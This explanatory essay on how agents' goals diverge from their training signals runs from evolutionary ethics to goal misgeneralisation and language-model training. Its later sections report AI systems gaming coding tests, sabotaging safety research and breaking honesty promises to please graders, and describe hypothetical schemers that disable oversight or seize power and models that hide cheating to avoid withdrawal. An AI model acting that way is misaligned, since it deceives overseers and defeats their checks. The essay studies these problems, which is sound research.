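The philosopher Sharon Street argued in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) that the origin of our values creates a problem for *realism*, the view that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone values. She first claims that natural selection greatly influenced people's basic evaluative tendencies, such as returning favours and caring more for their own children than for strangers. If humans had evolved to live more like lions, men might feel that they sometimes had to kill another male's offspring. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the truths about value they believe in.

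Realists could deny any relation between selection and evaluative truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to that truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Reflection could not reliably correct the resulting errors, because people test evaluative judgements against other evaluative judgements, which selection also influenced. The woman with three standards could compare them in every order without detecting a bias that affected all her comparisons.

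Alternatively, realists could say that recognising truths about value helped our ancestors survive, just as recognising predators did. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one explains the facts better. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not caring for children was good independently of what anyone valued.

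Street concludes that we should give up realism, but she does not ask anyone to give up their values. If what is valuable depends on what people value, it takes no lucky coincidence for the two to match. But this view makes the order of reflection more troubling. If the woman could have ended up with either honesty or status, depending on the order in which she reflected, there may be no fact about which she should have kept, unless her original standards somehow settle it.

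The realist philosopher David Enoch replied in "The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism" (2010). He assumes that survival, or whatever selection favours, is at least somewhat good. Because selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, their values will then tend to agree with the truth, even though the truth did not influence selection. Similarly, two clocks can agree without affecting each other if someone set them both to the right time.

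Critics object that Enoch's assumption is itself a judgement that selection would have given us whether or not it was true. A realist can answer that we cannot defend our most basic abilities without using them, since even an eye test involves looking at something. This answer is only partly convincing, because the explanation of how eyesight evolved refers to the things animals saw, such as cliffs they needed to avoid, while the explanation of why animals strive to survive works equally well if survival has no value of its own.

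Enoch therefore shows that realists can explain the match without contradicting their own beliefs, but he gives little help to someone who doubts his assumption that survival is somewhat good. The assumption also supports only a small part of what most people believe about value. For example, a parent could not work out from it how to weigh a child's comfort against a stranger's life.

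## Why a planner's goals can fit its training signal and still differ from it

The regress suggests an explanation for drift, the growing disagreement between an agent's criterion and the signal that shaped it. Fitness shaped the rat's taste for sweetness, that taste shaped the value the rat places on an orchard, and the rat judges its plans by that value. If each step is slightly inaccurate, the last criterion might have little to do with fitness. But a criterion can also go wrong in a single step, because feedback cannot distinguish between two criteria that have agreed so far.

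### Criteria that earn the same feedback

Suppose there are six kinds of food in the world, and a rat's criterion is a ranking of them from best to worst, which gives 720 possible rankings. Only four of the foods grow where the rat lives, and it has learned the right order for those four from experience. Thirty of the 720 rankings put the four foods in that order, and they differ only in where they place the two foods the rat has never encountered.

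Any of the thirty would have led the rat to the same meals and the same rewards, and more experience of the same four foods would not narrow them down. The criterion is *underdetermined*, meaning that the rat's feedback fits several criteria equally well. If a fifth food starts to grow nearby, rats that used to behave identically may choose differently from one another.

### The coin at the end of the level

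*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. One demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward.

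The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it had been the same whether the agent pursued the coin or the place where the coin lay.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), compared a trained agent with a scripted one that randomly chose between moving right, jumping right and dropping right. The scripted agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain such a small difference, so the result is not evidence that it was looking for the coin.

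When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at getting it in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent learned to get the coin anywhere in the level, even where no coin had appeared during training.

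When several criteria fit the feedback equally well, the feedback does not determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, although colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training. Researchers attribute such preferences to *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others when its data allow several.

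The CoinRun agent had no built-in simulator, so its "goal" is a description of its behaviour. To make the description more precise, Langosco and colleagues compared the probability that a goal-seeker would produce a given path through a grid with the probability that a simple device reacting to the square in front of it would. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker, while paths that mostly wandered had a probability of about 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

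### When the revealing cases are rare

A proxy goal can survive training even if pursuing it sometimes lowers the agent's reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if some way of pursuing the proxy perfectly would do badly by the intended goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly on every level then has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this agent.

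In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse searched for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in about 1% of the levels was enough to stop the mouse from heading for the dish instead of the cheese.

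Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary that selects for high regret keeps choosing those levels for training. In the corner maze, all the versions they tested worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best version, which used a program to calculate each maze's highest possible score, worked at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

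When the method's adversary had to estimate the best possible score from past attempts, poor estimates sometimes misled it, and in one maze with keys and chests, ordinary training did better than one version of the method. The method also needs a source of levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Someone who had never thought of moving the coin might not supply either.

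### What a chain of proxies can lose

A chain of criteria could add errors of its own, which we can measure using correlation. Two quantities have a correlation of 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Suppose that across the foods a rat meets, fitness correlates at 0.8 with sweetness, and sweetness correlates at 0.8 with the rat's learned values. The learned values still may not follow fitness closely.

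The guarantee is much weaker than that. If the two links have correlations a and b, *When is correlation transitive* shows that the correlation between the two ends must lie in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When both links are 0.8, the range is 0.64 ± 0.36, or from 0.28 to 1.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The scores a criterion gives the foods, with their average subtracted from each, can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per food. The correlation between two criteria is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so 0.8 corresponds to about 36.9°. *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions* (Castano, Paksoy and Zhang, 2014) proves that the angle between two arrows is never more than the sum of their angles to a third. The angle between the first and last criteria in a chain can therefore be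 as large as the sum of the angles between neighbors. For three links with correlations of 0.8, that sum is 110.6°, which is more than a right angle, so the correlation between the first and last criteria can be negative.

| Links of 0.8 | Largest possible angle | Lowest possible correlation | Correlation if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36.9° | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 73.7° | 0.28 | 0.64 |
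| 3 | 110.6° | −0.35 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 147.5° | −0.84 | 0.41 |

The worst case occurs when every link errs in the same direction. For example, suppose foods vary in energy and in nearness to the burrow, that both vary by the same amount, and that the two are unrelated. The original criterion is energy alone, and each later criterion gives more weight to nearness:

| Criterion | Weight on energy | Weight on nearness |
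| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| After one link | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After two links | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| After three links | −0.35 | 0.94 |

Each criterion correlates at 0.8 with the one before it, yet the last one favours foods with less energy. This could happen if nearness were easier to detect than energy at every level. If the errors are independent, the correlations multiply, so three links give 0.8³, or about 0.51. The average is also about 0.51 if all arrangements of the arrows that fit the links are equally likely. Knowing what causes the correlations would allow a better estimate.

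Checking the last criterion directly against the first signal restores agreement between them. If some process removes every final criterion whose correlation with fitness is below 0.8, those that remain all lie within 36.9° of fitness, however long the chain was. Natural selection roughly does this, because rats whose learned values lead them to starve leave few descendants.

The check covers only the outcomes that agents meet, so it doesn't narrow down the thirty rankings of six foods. It also stops working once a criterion no longer affects survival, as in Ackley and Littman's account of shielding. And a high correlation across all outcomes is weak evidence about the few that a planner picks, since planners tend to pick outcomes they overrate.

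### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that an agent trained with policy-gradient methods has reward as its goal. These methods are a family of model-free algorithms that includes the one used in CoinRun. Textbooks often suggest the view he disputes by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. Turner uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

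Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the shop is nearby" or "the evening will be fun." If none of those thoughts was about reward, the experience does not create a desire for reward. Someone who ate the pizza to activate their reward circuits would strengthen that motive instead. Turner accepts that this happens and that some people care about reward for its own sake, but he sees it as only one way values can form.

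He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". A person might train a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot might later work out that the button changes how it thinks. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could make the robot care about buttons and neglect rubbish.

Turner argues that selecting the agents that get the most reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that try to maximise it.

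Some learning algorithms are proven to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to try every action, and a real agent that did so would soon be dead. Turner points out that if the conditions of these proofs held for people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it.

Turner's argument shows that a reinforcement learner doesn't want reward by definition, but it is weaker as a prediction of what learners will want. A model-free algorithm can produce a network that plans, as one did in Sokoban, and such a network could plan to get reward. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. The argument also applies less strongly to MuZero, because its designers built in a search for moves with high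 predicted reward.

In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in theories of the human mind. Whatever plays the role of reward in people should be simple enough to be an innate signal, but also something people value and try to achieve. If Turner is right, the innate signal and what people value don't have to be the same thing.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, compare predictions about AI goals in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). Their model concerns "cognitive patterns", which include motives and rules of thumb. It predicts that training will favour patterns whose actions cause those same patterns to be selected. They draw the process as a causal graph, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. A simplified version has one path:

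1. A pattern influences what the AI system does in training.
2. The action has results, such as code that passes its tests or a user who is pleased.
3. The results bring a high reward.
4. The reward strengthens the pattern, which therefore still influences the system in deployment, when people put it to use.
5. This influence gives the pattern some power over what happens in the long run.

A pattern can aim at almost any point on this path and still produce the behaviour that training rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish three families of motivation that could fit training extremely well:

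| Family | Final aim | Why it does well in training | What it might do in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or being selected | It pursues selection or one of its close causes | Look for new ways to get reward or be selected |
| Schemers | Almost any long-term goal | Being selected is a means to power | Disable oversight or take power |
| Kludges | A mixture of proxies, such as passing tests and pleasing users | The proxies led to reward | Pursue the same proxies where they no longer fit |

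Suppose patterns from the three families start with influence in the ratio 1:2:7 and always recommend the same actions. Training strengthens them all by the same factor, so the ratio is still 1:2:7 after a million updates. The outcome therefore depends on which patterns were present early and which ones the network learns easily. For instance, language models that cheat on coding tests could be seeking reward or following a kludge.

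A schemer's final aim can differ completely from its training signal. A schemer that wanted to fill the world with bridges would still do well in training if it understood that doing well would give it a chance to build them later. Checking its behaviour against the signal would not reveal this aim, because the schemer works out what the signal rewards and acts accordingly. The chain of proxies involves no such concealment, since a rat with bad taste in food does not try to hide it.

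Different human motives can plausibly survive the same selection. Some people seek status more than others, some enjoy risk, and some want children. All these motives were presumably compatible with leaving descendants in the past, but they lead to very different lives now. However, much of what people want comes from culture and from reflection on their own standards, and the model leaves out both. If AI systems come to reflect on their goals or pass them to one another, those processes could matter more than the original selection.

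### Whether drift needs nested levels

Image classifiers can fail in much the same way as the CoinRun agent. A network that has seen cows mainly on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because grass was a good clue in its training photographs. The classifier has no plans and is trained on one signal, so a chain of criteria cannot explain the failure. On this view, drift is ordinary generalisation error, and it seems different only because the learner acts.

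CoinRun fits this view well. A single reward was enough to produce the wrong goal, and moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected it without removing a level of selection.

However, the same agent also shows that an extra link can introduce another mismatch. Like DreamerV3, it had an actor that learned using a critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest scores near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's standard would have stopped at the wall, but this one went through it all 114 times. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, which the researchers call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

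This could still be generalisation error, since the actor and the critic may have generalised differently from the same levels. But the training signal at each link does not fully determine what is learned there, so even a critic with perfect estimates would not guarantee that the actor learned the right goal.

Nesting has a clearer effect when one learner's predictions become another learner's rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, presumably because reward tended to follow, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

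Suppose the top of the ladder is worth 0.5 per visit, and finishing the level is worth 1 and ends the game. Visiting the top once and then finishing earns 1.5, while visiting it four times without finishing earns 2. The planner gets stuck because it mistakenly counts a prediction of reward as a reward. An agent that learned its own values from the game's real rewards would not get stuck for this reason, because the ladder's value would fall if no reward ever followed.

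A single level can produce something similar. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although it could use only half of them. The change in the maze caused this behaviour, whereas the agent on the ladder was doing what its reward function favoured in its training game.

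Researchers could separate the two explanations by training some agents on a true reward, others on a learned model of that reward, and others on a model of that model, all on the same levels. If disagreement with the true reward grew with each added model, even on familiar levels, the chain of models would be contributing to drift. If all the groups did equally badly, and only on unfamiliar levels, generalisation error would be enough to explain the drift. The existing evidence shows that drift can occur without nested models, although nesting can produce mistakes that would not occur without it.

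### The dispute over evolution

Writers on AI risk often use human evolution to argue that training will produce unintended goals. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. Quintin Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution and AI training work too differently for this comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become far more capable and the methods for keeping them safe stop working.

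Evolution changes genes, which shape a brain and how it learns. The brain then learns for a lifetime, and most of what it learns dies with it. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes one step. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts the network's own connections at every step. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* likewise notes that natural selection shapes the rules by which a brain learns, whereas gradient descent is itself such a rule.

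Pope argues that AI training would go wrong the way evolution did only if developers built an inner learner whose objective left out human values, gave it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, because it would also be a very inefficient way to make a capable system.

If Pope is right, AI training resembles a person's learning more than it does human evolution, so the relevant comparison is between people's adult values and their inborn rewards. Adult values match those rewards more closely than they match fitness, since most people do value food, warmth and company, but Turner's pizza eater suggests that the match is still loose.

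*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that an event can still be evidence about other cases when we know why it happened. Otherwise, we would have to reject most arguments from comparable cases. Pope's account of other animals is also a little too simple, because some pass on what they learn, as young songbirds do when they copy older tutors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. A complete guide to deception could not fit in so little space, so evolution sometimes produced a simpler solution: people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational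 patterns, so a network could learn to sound friendly without being friendly. Their *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* adds that any method of growing a superintelligence, even one with no parallel in biology, is likely to run into complications.

The point about the genome weakens the case for expecting AI systems to share human virtues, but it doesn't show which goals they will have instead. A network with room for many patterns could store accurate ones as easily as misleading ones. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder has a purpose and can change which animals to breed when the puppies turn out badly. But a breeder sees only how a dog has behaved so far, so two dogs with different temperaments could pass the same tests.

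How much Pope's objection matters depends on what someone uses evolution to prove. Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that want it. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, whatever the mechanism. The differences Pope describes do count against a forecast that AI systems will drift as far from their training as humans have from fitness, because that forecast depends on the mechanisms being similar. The more modest claim that gradient descent can produce the wrong goal does not depend on evolution, because gradient descent did so in CoinRun.

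## Where language models get the standards they act on

The CoinRun agent learned from a single reward. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, goes through several kinds of training in turn, and any of them could have supplied the standard behind a given choice. Suppose someone asks a model for a function that passes five tests, and one of the tests is wrong. The model can write a correct function and report the bad test, or it can add a special case that gives the answer the bad test demands. At least four sources could affect what it does:

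| Source | What it contributes | How researchers isolate its effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Practice at predicting human text, including text about how AI systems behave | Train models from scratch on text that differs in one respect |
| Principles and example answers | Documents that set out rules, and answers to imitate | Vary the documents or answers, then give every model the same later training |
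| Reinforcement learning | A higher probability for answers that a grader scores well | Compare copies of the model saved at different points in training |
| Prompt | Instructions for the present conversation | Change the instructions and leave the network alone |

It is unclear whether language models have a separate evaluator, just as it was unclear for the network that planned in Sokoban. A model's "standard" here means whatever in the network makes it favour one outcome over another.

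### Whether a model has stable preferences

If a model's choices were random, there would be no standard to explain. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for a set of scores that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, the score of an outcome x varies from one question to the next around an average, μx, with a variance of σx²:

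probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If x averages 1.0, y averages 0.4 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

The scores fitted larger models better, and larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

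Larger models also had more similar scores, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because companies pretrain their models on overlapping text. They did not test this explanation, and the similarity could also come from companies using similar example answers and rewards.

Most of these results concern what models say they prefer. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it might deny this if asked directly. We can't infer from either answer what it would do if lives depended on its actions.

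### What each stage leaves behind

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of pretraining directly by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened the effect but did not remove it.

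*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through this later training. It attributes most of those values to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The models then went through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with the better one labelled. This usually changed their values little, because the two answers in widely used datasets tend to express similar values. When the two answers expressed sharply different values, preference optimisation could override what the model had learned from the examples.

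The order of the stages matters too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They made eleven sets of training data, in which one group supplied anything from 0% to 100% of the answers, and trained three models on them. Some models received only supervised fine-tuning. Others went on to preference optimisation, to a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or to both in either order. Liu and colleagues then measured:

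agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

On questions that the training data covered, every sequence of training stages exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers might agree with Democrats on 80 questions and with Republicans on 20, which gives an agreement of 0.8 rather than 0.7. Sequences that ended with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance less than those that ended with preference optimisation.

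Liu and colleagues next tried to remove a model's existing preferences. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought every model back to neutral. Preference optimisation left models close to where they started unless the opposing group supplied a clear majority of the answers. From some starting points, no mixture of data restored balance in the training sequences that included GRPO.

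GRPO scores several of the model's own answers and strengthens those that do better than the rest. If all the answers are the same, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. Suppose a model gives the Republican answer 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers. The chance that at least one of them is Republican is about 8% (1 − 0.99⁸). A strong existing preference can therefore persist because it limits the feedback the model receives. The woman who compared status, honesty and friendship had a similar problem, because what she discarded early could not influence her later judgements.

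A model can also inherit preferences from another model. When Liu and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate larger ones on ordinary tasks, the smaller models picked up the larger ones' political preferences. The training data contained no explicit opinion questions, so searching it might not reveal where the preferences came from.

### Written principles against later rewards

Many developers write down principles for their models in a constitution or model specification. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, examined what happens to such principles when later training rewards breaking them. They first taught five rules to gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, using synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. The rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Another rule, a preference for certain cheeses,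 made it easy to check whether the training had worked. After this training, the models almost always picked the preferred cheese, which the original model rarely did.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models that had learned the constitution reached 60% by then and had nearly caught up by step 120. They still reached 65% when they were also still rewarded for following the constitution on some other requests. The delay did not depend on the rule against harm, because a constitution without that rule slowed the change about as much.

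The constitution had some lasting effects. After separate training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with a constitution cheated on new coding tasks, but they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the training.

The experiment also varied the reasons behind the rules. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. When asked about their choices, the models that had learned reasons cited the appropriate ones, so they could name the C1 behind their C0. But C0 held up about equally well against the opposing rewards in all three versions, so having a C1 made little difference. The reason a model gave for following a rule would therefore reflect its training documents, but might not explain why the rule persisted.

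Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same rewards, did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. The rule against harm apparently still influenced the models' written reasoning after it had mostly stopped influencing their answers.

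### The same rewards under different prompts

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the models still cheated but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour.

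Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, models that had learned the tricks used them nearly every time. Jose and Stastny scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, including how often a model framed a colleague for misconduct. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the permission in the prompt, but with it they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Another replication, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from the permission.

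Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed the effect with two harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." After they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, which reduced the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour during training.

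In a simplified case, training a model to imitate a word raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, 1 − p drops from 0.99 to 0.05, so training pushes the model much less towards Spanish. Similarly, if the prompt permits cheating, the model may be able to learn to cheat without also becoming an assistant that would cheat against instructions.

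Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced the opposite effect. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that included an incorrect test, with a prompt urging it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. The model cheated 28% of the time. They discarded the cheating answers and kept 146 honest ones, along with the reasoning that led to them. When they trained the model on this material with the original prompt in place, it cheated less on new problems. When they removed the prompt during training, it cheated significantly more than before training, although every answer it had learned from was honest.

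The prompt had influenced the model's reasoning even when its answers were honest. Half of the honest answers came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on these answers without the prompt seems to have taught the model to reason this way unasked. Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same answers. Every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it, although GPT-4.1, which had cheated often before training, cheated less afterwards.

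This was one small dataset on one kind of task. Azarbal and colleagues had also not yet trained a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning caused the effect. And the model may have learned a habit of thinking about tests rather than a desire to pass them. Their follow-up, *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*, showed that changing the prompt can also help. They selected GPT-4.1-mini's answers by a score that was easy to game, such as a count of keywords. Training on those answers normally taught the model to game its scores, but wording the training prompts differently prevented this.

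In both inoculation prompting and the experiment with honest answers, the grader's standard stayed the same, but the models ended up with different tendencies. The feedback did not fully determine what they would learn, and the prompt helped to settle it. The prompt could do this only because the models already understood what permission and cheating were, mostly from human text. To explain such a model's standards, we therefore have to trace causes back through the grader to the people who designed it, and also through the text to the people who wrote it.

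Earlier learning can also be hard to override. Jose and Stastny tried to give the permission in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Other documents linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning, an association the model did not already have, and these did affect later training as intended. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had linked cheating with bad character too firmly for the documents to undo.

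Models from different families also start with different tendencies. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss models readily extended cheating from training examples to new exploits, while Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to cheat.

### Standards that depend on the context

The prompt can also determine which learned behaviour appears. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two models that cheated nearly 100% of the time with a particular instruction in the training prompt, and almost never after the researchers removed it.

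Results like this can be falsely reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, even though the question wasn't about recipes.

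Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in inoculation prompting. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the instruction still in place. The trained model behaved well under most prompts, but when given the exact training instruction, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time. The figure was 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. In both cases, a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem. The experiments used imitation, so the rates could differ after reinforcement learning.

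### A model as its own judge

Developers can also use a model's own judgements as its reward, which turns the series of criteria into a loop. The loop begins with the standards that the first version to act as judge got from earlier training. If that version is biased, the bias could grow as each version judges the answers that train the next. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Suppose a human answer deserves 7 points and the model's answer deserves 6, but the judge adds 2 points for a familiar style. Training will favour the model's answer, and the next version may favour that style even more. Self-approval can also fail in another way. The model that Jose and Stastny trained on documents about cheating rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did, yet became more misaligned by learning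 from it. An outside check, such as running the code on correct tests, would catch some of these errors because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

### Models that aim at being scored well

A model could also adopt the grader's verdict itself as its standard. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model allows for such *fitness-seekers*, whose final aim is reward or selection. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen divides them further:

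- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode, which includes all the actions that share that reward.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the rewards that will strengthen its present action.
- An *influence-seeker* wants to keep affecting how the AI system behaves, even if this means giving up reward now.

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task, and its developers then ask it to review the work, with a separate reward for finding faults. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would probably report the cheating, because the review is a new episode and the old reward no longer matters to it. An influence-seeker might stay silent if reporting it could lead the developers to withdraw the model.

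Mallen finds fitness-seekers plausible because a single simple aim would work in every training task, so training would often strengthen it. A schemer would also have to work out, each time, that a high score served its long-term goal, and training might weaken this unnecessary step. Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. If they do, developers who train away the ones they notice may be left with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect.

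Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this aim in models from OpenAI. They changed what the models believed about their graders:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on synthetic documents which implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.
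3. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest, and compared how often each broke it.

They applied this test to copies of the o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Point in the run | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
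| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later point, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader preferred. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Such a model could keep the same U in the planner's formula, scoring outcomes by how well the grader will rate them. New information about the grader changes only the simulator's prediction, but that change can reverse the model's choice. The grader's standards then explain much of what the model does, though the reason U depends on the grader's ratings has to lie in the model's training.

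Signs of the same aim also appear outside this experiment. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that the main aim of the agents in one security incident seemed to be learning how their evaluators scored them. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Grader awareness is weaker evidence than the difference in broken promises, because a model could be aware of its grader without that affecting its aims.

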